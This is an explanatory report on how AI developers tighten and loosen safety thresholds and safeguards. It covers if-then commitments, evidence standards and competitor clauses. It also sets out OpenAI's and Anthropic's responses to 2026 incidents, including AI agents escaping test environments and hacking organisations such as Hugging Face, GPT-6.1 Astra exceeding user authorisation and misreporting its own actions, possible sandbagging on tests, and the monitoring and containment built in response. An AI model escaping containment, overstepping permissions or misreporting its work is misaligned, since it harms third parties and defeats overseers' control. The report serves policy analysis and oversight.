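# How safety thresholds for AI systems are tightened and loosened: correction by evidence and competition between developers

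## What is a safety threshold, and what does it mean to tighten one?

A safety threshold is a point, set in advance by an AI developer or a government, past which an AI system needs more testing or stronger protection, or must be halted. A developer usually sets its own thresholds in a safety framework, a published policy that states which dangers the company watches for and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. The first framework appeared in September 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), published by a non-profit that tests AI models, compares twelve frameworks, all of which include a procedure for revision. Several developers have already revised theirs, sometimes making the requirements stricter and sometimes looser. To judge a revision, it helps to know which part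 of the threshold changed and why.

### From a threat to a release decision

Most frameworks rest on what Holden Karnofsky, in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, calls if-then commitments. If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development until they are. These commitments appeal partly because people who disagree about the future can sign the same one. It brings safeguards soon if dangerous models arrive next year, and requires little beyond the cost of testing if they never arrive.

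Biological weapons are the most developed case. The developer starts with a threat model, an account of how the harm would come about. In Karnofsky's threat model, an AI model replaces a human expert adviser, so that far more people could produce and release a biological weapon. The developer then derives a threshold from the threat model. Anthropic's threshold in its 2025 policy, as reproduced by METR, was the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

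The ideal way to test whether a model helps people build weapons would be to have novices try to build and release one with its help, and compare them with a group that had only textbooks and a search engine. Nobody can run that experiment, so testers use laboratory tasks with harmless organisms, trials in which people write protocols with and without the model's help, and sets of questions. They deliberately make these substitutes easier than the real task, so a model that fails them probably could not guide a weapon-maker. A model that passes may or may not be able to, so passing is much weaker evidence of danger than failing is of safety.

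Tests did not clear Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports an uplift of 1.82 times on raw protocol scores, short of the doubling that Anthropic had named beforehand as a warning sign. It also reports a score of about 35 percent on a test of practical virology knowledge, where human experts average about 22 percent. These results did not prove that the model could help a novice build a weapon, but Anthropic could not rule it out, so it provisionally treated the threshold as crossed. OpenAI reasoned the same way about GPT-5 later in 2025.

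That finding meant that safeguards were required. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the company's early scheme as a series of "AI Safety Levels", each a set of protections for more capable models. The relevant level, ASL-3, required defences against misuse and security strong enough that non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal the model's weights, the numerical parameters that would let anyone run a copy. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model if its abilities were well short of the threshold, or if they had passed it, the ASL-3 safeguards were in place, and a further assessment confirmed that the model needed nothing stronger. Claude Opus 4 could be released only under the second condition.

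The weak link in this chain is the step from test to threat. Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages (ideation, acquisition, enhancement, formulation, delivery and evasion) and multiply the chances of getting through each, given success so far:

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₆

If a model doubles the chance of passing the ideation stage, it doubles the overall chance of success, but that chance remains very small as long as formulation and delivery remain hard. Existing tests cluster at the early, knowledge-heavy stages, and none of the indicators the paper reviews measures delivery specifically. However, an attacker who can choose among several ways to acquire an agent has a better chance than any single route suggests, and laboratory automation is lowering the physical barriers.

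### Capability, risk and compute thresholds

The line in the biological example is a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability in a model that triggers required safeguards. A risk threshold is a stated limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that a company or society will tolerate. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, measured in floating-point operations, above which legal duties apply. The European Union's AI Act sets this threshold at 10²⁵ operations.

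*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) treats computation as a rough proxy for capability, and capability as a better but still imperfect proxy for risk. Measures closer to harm are harder to take. A developer can forecast training computation before training starts, so it is useful as a first filter, but it is a poor basis for a release decision. Measuring capability requires testing the model. Risk is harder still to estimate because it also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, whether they can access it, and how well society defends itself.

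Other industries use risk thresholds. Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a member of the public's risk of death unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. These limits apply to the harm itself, and a company could use them to compare dangers and notice if it were strict about cyberattacks but lax about pathogens. Setting a limit beforehand also makes it harder to decide afterwards that the estimated risk was acceptable.

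Risk thresholds are hard to use because risk is hard to estimate. There have been few serious AI incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between developers, who know their models, and governments, who know the attackers. A hard limit on risk also gives companies a reason to estimate low, and uncertain methods leave them plenty of room to do so. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the lack of reliable risk estimates among the reasons why industry frameworks rely on capability thresholds. Koessler and colleagues propose that companies state a risk threshold, use it to work out where the capability thresholds belong, and then base their decisions mostly on capability.

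This seems right, but developers have largely skipped the first step. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) found no developer that explicitly set a risk tolerance in terms of probability and severity. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades frameworks against risk-management practice, gave one developer 4 percent for setting a risk tolerance because its capability thresholds only implied one. xAI does publish a numerical limit, requiring its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry queries. That measures how well a safeguard performs on a benchmark, but not how much harm the remaining answers could do.

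Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that once a threshold no longer connects to a concrete harm, nobody can say how strong the matching safeguard should be. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, collects complaints that developers also define their thresholds so loosely that reasonable observers could disagree about whether a model has reached one. Anthropic has acknowledged the same problem with its own lower biological threshold, writing in April 2026 that it is hard to be confident whether a model passes it.

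### Five ways to tighten

A developer or a regulator can change five things about a safety standard, and its strictness depends on their combined effect.

| What changes | A tightening | A loosening |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Act once a model can help novices make a known agent, without waiting until it can help experts design a new one | Count only weapons with catastrophic potential, where any biological weapon counted before |
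| Required safeguards | Protect the weights against state-backed thieves as well as criminals | Excuse the security team from stopping certain insiders |
| Evidence standard | Treat the threshold as reached unless the developer can rule it out | Treat it as not reached until a trial proves it |
| Time of application | Apply safeguards during training and internal use | Apply them only at public release |
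| Scope | Add cyberattacks to a framework about biology | Drop cyberattacks again |

The evidence standard may matter most, though it gets the least attention. Changing it can change when safeguards are required, even if the threshold's wording stays the same. For example, the uplift of 1.82 times in the Claude Opus 4 results triggers safeguards if the developer must add them unless it can rule out the danger, but not if it must add them only once someone has shown the danger.

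A single framework can require safeguards at different times. OpenAI's has two tiers, High and Critical. A model at High needs security controls during development and its full misuse safeguards before deployment. A model at Critical needs safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. Frameworks vary more between companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists differences in how often developers test, how large a buffer they leave between a worrying test result and the threshold, and whether their last resort is to pause development or to delete the model's weights.

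A rewording can also tighten a threshold in some respects and loosen it in others. In 2025 Anthropic's upper weapons threshold concerned substantial uplift to "moderately resourced state programs" working on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. By April 2026 it concerned significant help to threat actors such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", with chemical or biological weapons whose damage could go far beyond that of COVID-19. On a plain reading, the threshold became stricter because a team needs less help than a state does before the help counts. It also became looser because the new wording sets a high minimum for the weapon's potential damage and leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons. The wording alone doesn't show whether the standard became stricter overall.

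Successive revisions can also move in opposite directions. According to its changelog, Anthropic added that upper threshold in March 2025, then in the next version widened the class of insiders whom its security standard did not have to stop. Counting these as one tightening and one loosening leaves out what matters, which is how much each change increased or reduced the danger.

### What moves the standard

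In a corrective ratchet, evidence of harm or danger moves a standard towards an adequate level, where it stays. In a competitive race, developers change their standards in response to rivals, regardless of the evidence of risk. Whether a standard was tightened or loosened is a poor guide to which process caused the change.

Correction by evidence can loosen a standard. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic acknowledged that, by the time models had serious cyber abilities, evidence might show that stricter safeguards were unnecessary, for instance because defenders had gained as much as attackers. Acting on such evidence would be correction, but a one-way ratchet, a rule that can tighten but never loosen, would forbid it. Competition can also tighten standards. Karnofsky hopes for a "race to the top" in which developers compete to build the safeguards that let them release powerful models. That would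 be welcome, but nothing about such a race would make developers stop at the right level of strictness.

In principle, one could separate correction by evidence from competition by asking whether the standard would have moved on the same evidence if no rival had acted. This is hard in practice because a rival's release both adds commercial pressure and provides information about what is now possible. Marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what is already present from other models and tools, makes the separation harder still because the estimate depends on what rivals have released. Suppose each developer accepts a model that adds up to one percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, measured against everything already on the market. Ten releases could each pass and together add ten points. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. Koessler and colleagues fear a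 worse version, in which each company behaves recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to. The estimate depends heavily on the choice of baseline. OpenAI measures help to novices against the tools available in 2021, so later releases cannot shift its baseline.

Under either process, a standard might settle at an adequate level. It might overshoot, so that developers withhold useful models for little gain in safety. This is more likely if every scare adds a requirement and no later finding can remove one. The standard might also weaken, as Anterola and colleagues expect when one company adopts looser or less verifiable triggers and others feel pressure to match it. Or it might never settle, because evaluators write harder tests once models max out the old ones, and a model that recognises a new test may underperform on it. Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than its predecessor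 in Anthropic's uplift trials, possibly because it recognised the tests or because the small samples made the results noisy.

### What "adequate" could mean

The most natural way to define a safety threshold is as a stated limit on expected harm. For each route to harm, Anterola and colleagues multiply the number of attempts per year (N) by the chance that an attempt succeeds (P) and the harm a success does (h). They subtract the same product for a world without AI, add up the routes, and scale the total by a factor s for how widely the developer exposes the model. This factor is 1 for public access through a programming interface, lower for access limited to vetted users, and possibly higher if anyone can download the weights.

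Added harm = s × Σ (N·P·h with AI − N·P·h without AI)

A standard would be adequate if the models it lets through, taken together, keep this figure under the limit. If the limit applied to each model separately, small increases in risk could add up to an unacceptable total without any one model exceeding it.

There is no agreed limit of this kind, and the difficulty of measuring harm is only part of the reason. The harm from cyberattacks can at least be estimated. The authors start from about $500 billion of damage a year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and find that public access to the most capable models adds far more than $1 billion, though several of their inputs are their own guesses. They decline to give a figure for biological attacks. Sophisticated modern ones are so rare that nobody has observed how often they are attempted, how likely an attempt is to be completed,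 or how many deaths result, so there is no record to correct a wrong estimate.

Even with better data, people would still disagree about values. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the yearly probability that regulators accept ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and the country. In figures that Koessler and colleagues cite, British authorities accept one in a million for the transport of dangerous substances, while a Swiss office rejects one in a billion for fixed installations and tunnels. With AI, the benefits are also hard to weigh. Maritime regulators have estimated benefits from company revenues, but that method would miss most of the value of a scientific discovery.

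Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked 166 experts about 98 statements. Most agreed that thresholds need a justification and that neither companies nor governments should set them alone, but they reached no consensus on what the justification should be. California's Senate Bill 53 sets numbers for the severity of a catastrophic risk but not for its probability. It defines one as a "foreseeable and material" risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

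## How have developers tightened thresholds after incidents and test results?

With no agreed limit on harm to enforce, developers have tightened their standards when test results or incidents made the existing ones look too weak. Some test results left open whether a model had crossed a threshold, and these mostly changed how much proof a developer wanted before it added safeguards. In the summer of 2026, models under test broke into the computers of real organisations in a series of incidents. These changed how developers train and test models internally, a stage that OpenAI's framework had regulated more lightly than release.

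### When tests cannot rule out the danger

In February 2025, members of Anthropic's safety team warned the chief executive, Dario Amodei, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. The company was about to release the model, and Amodei was closing a funding round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, he delayed the release for almost a week for further tests, a delay he called painful. The team concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it under its unchanged safety threshold.

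Three months later, the tests did not show that Claude Opus 4 was safe to release without the ASL-3 safeguards, so Anthropic released it with them. The policy put the burden of proof on the company, and Claude Opus 4 was the first model for which this made a difference.

In July 2025, OpenAI likewise treated ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user, as High in biology, although it had no definite evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. That December, Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI*, a short Bloomberg notice, that the company was assuming new models could pose a High risk in cybersecurity. In February 2026, OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and treated it as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, according to its system card, the safety report that accompanies a model.

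OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a High capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical capability as one that could open unprecedented routes. In cybersecurity, a Critical model can, with little or no human guidance, find unknown flaws in secure systems or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out this level of capability in Astra, a model still in development. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* reports that the company paused all work on Astra that fell short of its stricter security requirements and promised to have government agencies and independent organisations test the model before release.

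OpenAI presented this as a preliminary finding. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI confirmed about four weeks later, on 3 September, that the model, by then called GPT-6 Astra, had reached Critical. The precaution was justified, at least by OpenAI's own assessment. OpenAI could still release the model because the framework requires sufficient safeguards at Critical but does not forbid release. It began a limited rollout the same week and kept the full cyber abilities for a small group of testers.

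### Who has to prove what

These decisions made the standard stricter by changing how much evidence triggers safeguards, without rewording any capability threshold. Suppose a developer has finished its tests and estimates the probability that the model has the dangerous ability. One possible rule requires safeguards only if the tests show the ability, say if the probability is above 95 percent. Another requires them unless the tests rule the ability out, say unless the probability is below 5 percent. Both rules require safeguards at 98 percent and neither requires them at 2 percent, but only the second requires them at 40 percent.

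The argument for the second rule depends on what the two possible mistakes cost. Call the cost of unnecessary safeguards C, and the harm that safeguards would have prevented on a dangerous model L. Safeguards are worth having when

p × L > C, or in other words p > C / L

If a missed danger is twenty times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 5 percent. Even without a figure for the harm from a missed danger, the burden belongs with the developer as long as that harm is many times larger than the harm from a false alarm. It very likely seems to be for a weapon that could start a pandemic.

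A rule that requires safeguards unless the developer can rule out a dangerous capability also covers more models over time. Once models score as well as human experts on a test of laboratory knowledge, developers can no longer use the test to rule out the capability, and every new model's status is uncertain until somebody builds a harder test. A developer that wants to avoid the safeguards therefore has a reason to fund better tests. If safeguards were required only after a test showed the capability, the developer would have a reason to keep the old tests.

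A weakness of this process is that the developer decides what counts as ruling out a level. Anthropic could not rule out ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4, but it announced that it had ruled out the next level, ASL-4. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* points out that in 2023 the company had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, including the test results that would serve as warning signs. By May 2025 its policy contained high-level capability thresholds for ASL-4 but no such warning signs. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels work. Even if that is right, outsiders had no test, fixed in advance, for checking the claim that the model was safely below ASL-4.

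OpenAI also makes this decision internally. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the result. Future leaders could go back to requiring positive proof of danger without changing the written thresholds. A precautionary designation is therefore easier to undo than a written requirement, and the change would be harder for outsiders to notice.

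### OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

In mid-July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity evaluation left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. According to the chronology in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own models were responsible. Astra was not one of the models involved.

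OpenAI first stopped the kind of work that had gone wrong. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the company paused its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It then built a more limited way to run code and assessed workloads individually before letting them resume.

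OpenAI announced the larger changes on 18 August, about five weeks after the attack. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for them, the Hugging Face incident and the preliminary finding about Astra. The company had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. During the pause, it hardened its research environments and attacked them to find weaknesses. This training had resumed under tighter controls by the time of the announcement, according to an AFP report in ARY News, *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026). The largest reinforcement-learning run that OpenAI had planned was still on hold while the company ran smaller ones to see how the models behaved. That hold ended on 28 August, according to OpenAI's September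 post *Path to Astra*.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the slowdown would affect later models, but he still expected to release new ones soon. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, a vice president for research and safety, as saying that researchers whose work did not yet comply would wait "as long as it takes to get there." A significant share of the work on Astra was still waiting in mid-August.

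OpenAI meant the new monitoring rule to last. Automated classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a small unit of text) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to alert a human within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false positive. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. Like the precautionary designations, this rule places the burden of proof on those who want to proceed, but it applies to a single training run.

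The rule first covered all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, the generation before Astra. After 7 August, OpenAI extended it to every use of Astra with tools. Business Today reported that by the autumn it covered all frontier reinforcement-learning runs and evaluations, and employees' use of the coding agent Codex.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the inference compute it covers (the computation used to run a model). The increase in the company's total computing bill is proportionally smaller, and the cost varies between workloads. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that, according to a spokesperson, OpenAI would not pass the cost on directly to customers. Monitoring is still a more demanding commitment than a two-week pause because the expense continues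 and grows with use.

OpenAI also announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, much of which, as The Free Press Journal notes, dates from 2023. The new version would bring together the safeguards for training and deployment. It does not appear to have come out by the end of November, so the April 2025 text remains in force. The Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI (2026) published in May 2026, two months before the attack, is a separate document that explains how the company's practices fit Californian and European law. The strictest rules OpenAI has adopted since July are therefore in blog posts and internal procedures, and not yet in the framework that is supposed to bind the company.

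### The September halt and the shelved model

On 20 September a research model in training got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot, although OpenAI had meant the model to work offline. The new monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours after the alert.

The September detection is better evidence for the monitoring than OpenAI's test on the July attack, because the system caught something new. When the company replayed the recorded activity from July, the new system gave an alert around 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, but OpenAI had designed it with that attack in mind. However, staff were slow to stop the September run. If the August rule applied to this run as OpenAI had described it, they should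 have paused it within about half an hour of receiving the alert.

OpenAI then stopped all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. IT之家, a Chinese technology site, says the halt lasted 11 days, and The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. The company has since built a central control that can stop a research workload within 35 seconds of an order. This fixes part of what went wrong in September, but it cannot shorten the time people take to decide to give the order.

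On 28 September, with the halt still in force, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The model had no part in the incident eight days earlier. In internal tests it had gone beyond what users authorised, sometimes turning to outside tools when this was unsafe, and had given inaccurate accounts of its own actions. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that it was more deceptive than its predecessor. It was also less "lazy", giving up less often on hard tasks. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, described a trade-off in which an agent that pushes through obstacles may also push through limits its user wanted it to respect. OpenAI kept the underlying model and, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, plans to find out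 what caused the regression.

The decision widened the scope of OpenAI's standard in practice. The 2025 framework tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. Overstepping a user's permission falls under none of these, and the framework lists "undermining safeguards" only as a subject for research. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but OpenAI has not published a number or test that defines the bar. If a later model passes, outsiders will have trouble telling whether the model improved or OpenAI lowered the bar.

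OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes the system that grew out of these events. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment among employees, and another before external deployment. OpenAI trains frontier models without live internet access and tests its containment by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. It relies mostly on containment and monitoring during research, when it knows least about how a model will behave, and more on the model's own alignment as access widens. It has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

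Safety cases go further than "cannot rule out" designations, which only add safeguards to a model that may be dangerous. In a safety case, the developer has to show that the model and its safeguards together are good enough before work continues. How much this requirement adds depends on who judges the case. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group "may" review decisions and a board committee may oversee them, but both are part of the company that wants to continue work on the model.

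### Anthropic's pauses and its delay

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its staff had reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Like OpenAI in its first response, Anthropic stopped the risky activity and examined it, but left its published capability thresholds unchanged.

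In the next tightening, Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, from November to January. Amodei announced the change on 30 November. CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* quotes him as saying that the delay of at least six weeks "was not due to any safety or security incidents" or to a credible concern that one had occurred. Anthropic would extend the delay if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory by January. The company had also pushed back the full internal deployment of a frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. These measures were voluntary, because Anthropic's policy rewrite of February 2026 had dropped its earlier pledge to pause when safeguards were inadequate.

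The start of pretraining depended on the state of the safeguards. A capability threshold could hardly have caused this delay, because there is no model to test before pretraining. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, describes the work the company wanted to finish first. It was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work, on top of dozens it had already moved, and setting up restricted computing clusters to make the model's weights harder to steal. It was also replacing outside software with its own and improving its training environments and data. It had already found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

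Even without a specific incident, Amodei had evidence that might justify a delay. In September, he had written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing drastically fast since about the summer and that risk prevention needed time to keep up. METR later examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with AI itself responsible for much of the difference, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. This supports the view that safeguards were at risk of falling behind, but it doesn't explain why the delay should be six weeks. Anthropic has linked that figure to its list of preparations, not to an estimate of risk.

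Amodei called a six-week delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He also described the company's delays as costly. Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, and its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced the delay. Investors showed no sign of objecting, but one day's trading is little evidence of what a delay costs over a year.

In the same announcement, Anthropic said it would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research that helps develop later models. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own abilities and uses the gains to improve itself further. Amodei has also proposed legislating a speed limit of this kind.

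At present the 14-day wait probably slows research little. Suppose that every 91 days a company trains a model that advances the frontier, and that each one makes research 20 percent faster than the last. Researchers still have the previous model during the wait, so the company loses 20 percent of the old pace for 14 days, or about 2.6 percent of the progress it would have made over the 91 days. If each model instead tripled the pace, the loss would be about 10 percent. The wait also takes up a larger share of the time if new models arrive more often, and if each generation depended on the one before, there could be no more than 26 in a year. The wait therefore slows runaway progress far more than ordinary progress, which seems to be the intention. Its effect will depend heavily on which models Anthropic counts as advancing the frontier.

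### What lasted, and who could check

The table compares the responses across the five parts of a safety standard that a developer can change. Response times start from the event or test result that prompted each change.

| Response | What moved | Time taken | What happened later | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 | Evidence standard, as applied | In place at release | No known reversal | Published test results, but Anthropic's own judgement |
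| OpenAI's High level in biology and cyber | Evidence standard | In place at launch | Cyber level rose to Critical | Published system cards, but OpenAI's own judgement |
| "Cannot rule out" Critical for Astra | Evidence standard, time of application | Restrictions announced with the finding | Became a definite finding in about four weeks | Tests by a British government institute |
| OpenAI's summer training pauses | Time of application | Within about five weeks | Training resumed under tighter controls | None of the new controls |
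| OpenAI's monitoring rule | Required safeguards | Within about five weeks | Coverage grew | OpenAI's own figures |
| Halt after 20 September | Time of application | Run stopped in under three hours, wider halt within days | Lifted after 11 days, with models offline | OpenAI's own account |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Scope | Before release | Still held back on 18 November | OpenAI's own tests |
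| OpenAI's reviews between stages | Time of application, evidence standard | Published four months after the attack | In force | Internal bodies |
| Anthropic's summer pauses | Time of application | By the end of August | Lasted several weeks | Anthropic's own account |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Time of application, required safeguards | No specific trigger | May be extended | Partial, through evaluators inside the company |
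| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Time of application | No specific trigger | New | Partial, through the same evaluators |

A developer that ends a pause has not necessarily loosened its standards. OpenAI lifted each of its halts, but training resumed first with more monitoring and then without internet access, so the standard was stricter than before. None of the lasting requirements in the table is known to have been withdrawn, but most are only months old, and no developer has yet had to maintain them through a long period without incidents.

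The response times also understate the full delay, because a company can respond only once it has noticed an incident. OpenAI learned of the July attack about a week after it began. Anadolu Agency reported that the evaluations in which Anthropic's models broke into other organisations went back to April, so some of the intrusions may have gone unnoticed for more than three months. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test in May, and Google disclosed this on 18 September after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*. Better monitoring helps a company notice incidents sooner, but it doesn't shorten the time the company then takes to tell anyone else.

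Outsiders have been able to check the dangers more easily than the remedies. The UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulation, and METR published an independent investigation of the Hugging Face attack in late August. But *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), an article from the Chinese financial outlet Yicai, reports that readers asked what evidence would show that OpenAI had hardened its research environments. Some suspected that "paused for safety" could become a convenient explanation for a training run that had gone badly. Nothing suggests that this happened at OpenAI, but a pause for either reason would look much the same from outside, and the public learned of the two-week pause only when it was over.

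The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had dissolved its central Preparedness team, which assesses whether models pose catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this. It said research leaders for each area of risk now report to Jain, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026).

Anthropic has offered a partial answer by letting independent evaluators work inside the company. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this commitment "employee-like access", and OpenAI has promised the same. METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace shows that such access can produce findings a company might have preferred not to advertise. But the blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that evaluators at the labs have not received full employee access, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual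 property to protect. An evaluator could fairly easily confirm that pretraining had not begun before January, but would need the company's internal usage logs to confirm that nobody had used a new model for research during its first 14 days. Those logs are the kind of record a company has most reason to keep private.

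## When have developers loosened thresholds, and how far did rivals' conduct drive it?

Before the incidents of summer 2026 made OpenAI and Anthropic stricter in practice, both companies had loosened parts of their written policies. In April 2025 OpenAI allowed itself to lower its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones. Anthropic went further in February 2026 and withdrew its promise to hold back any model it could not make safe enough. Both companies were preparing for what rivals might do, and neither cited a rival that had already done it. The companies gave reasons unrelated to competition for most of the other loosenings.

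### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI's April 2025 framework contains a competitor clause, which lets OpenAI lower the safeguards it requires in an area of capability if another company releases a model with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival has done this, publicly acknowledge its own adjustment, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support its claim that they are.

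The clause makes some sense because a safeguard prevents less harm once attackers can get the same help elsewhere. The rule that safeguards are worth having when p × L > C (the chance of danger times the harm they would prevent exceeds their cost) then needs another term. If a share s of attackers would simply switch to the rival's model, it becomes

p × L × (1 − s) > C

If a missed danger is twenty times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off rises from 5 to 25 percent when 80 percent of attackers would switch to the careless rival. But the rival can make the same calculation. Once OpenAI has lowered its safeguards, the rival would prevent less harm by adding its own, so neither company has much reason to restore safeguards first.

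The requirement to stay more protective than the careless rival limits how far OpenAI can loosen its safeguards, but the limit depends on how weak the rival's safeguards are. If the rival blocks 20 percent of dangerous requests, OpenAI could go from blocking 95 percent to 25 percent and still meet the requirement. Only the condition on overall risk would prevent this, and that condition gets easier to meet as other companies' models make the world more dangerous, because each further model adds less risk.

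The duty to announce an adjustment may be the most useful of the four conditions, since it would make any use of the clause public. However, OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. When its Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, but it may redact or summarise that reasoning, and it has no specific duty to announce that a rival's release changed the group's judgement.

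### What else OpenAI removed

In the same revision, OpenAI removed the Low and Medium capability levels and dropped persuasion from the framework. It said the two levels had played no operational part in its safety work, so removing them probably changed little.

Dropping persuasion mattered more, because the framework no longer requires OpenAI to add safeguards before release, however persuasive a model is. OpenAI now tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI decided that persuasion did not fit these criteria and that much of the problem needed solutions from society as a whole. It still bans the use of its products for political campaigning and investigates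 influence operations, but these measures restrict what users do with a model.

OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of research subjects, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Under the new criteria, OpenAI does not set a threshold for a danger it cannot measure, even if the harm would clearly be severe.

One of the strictest guidelines in OpenAI's 2025 framework was to halt further development if a model reached Critical in any category, until OpenAI had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model got that far, but GPT-6 Astra reached Critical in cybersecurity in September 2026 with the 2025 text still in force. OpenAI may regard its partial pause in August and the controls described in its blog posts as meeting the guideline. But because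 the framework doesn't define a Critical standard, outsiders can't tell whether the pause should have been wider or longer.

### Rivals in other companies' frameworks

Google DeepMind and Meta take rivals into account in other ways. Google DeepMind describes some of its measures as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would protect society only if all the relevant developers adopted them. It says its own adoption may depend on whether others adopt them too. Meta considers whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome. A model that offers no more help than one already available would not meet that test, so a rival's release can keep a later Meta model below the threshold.

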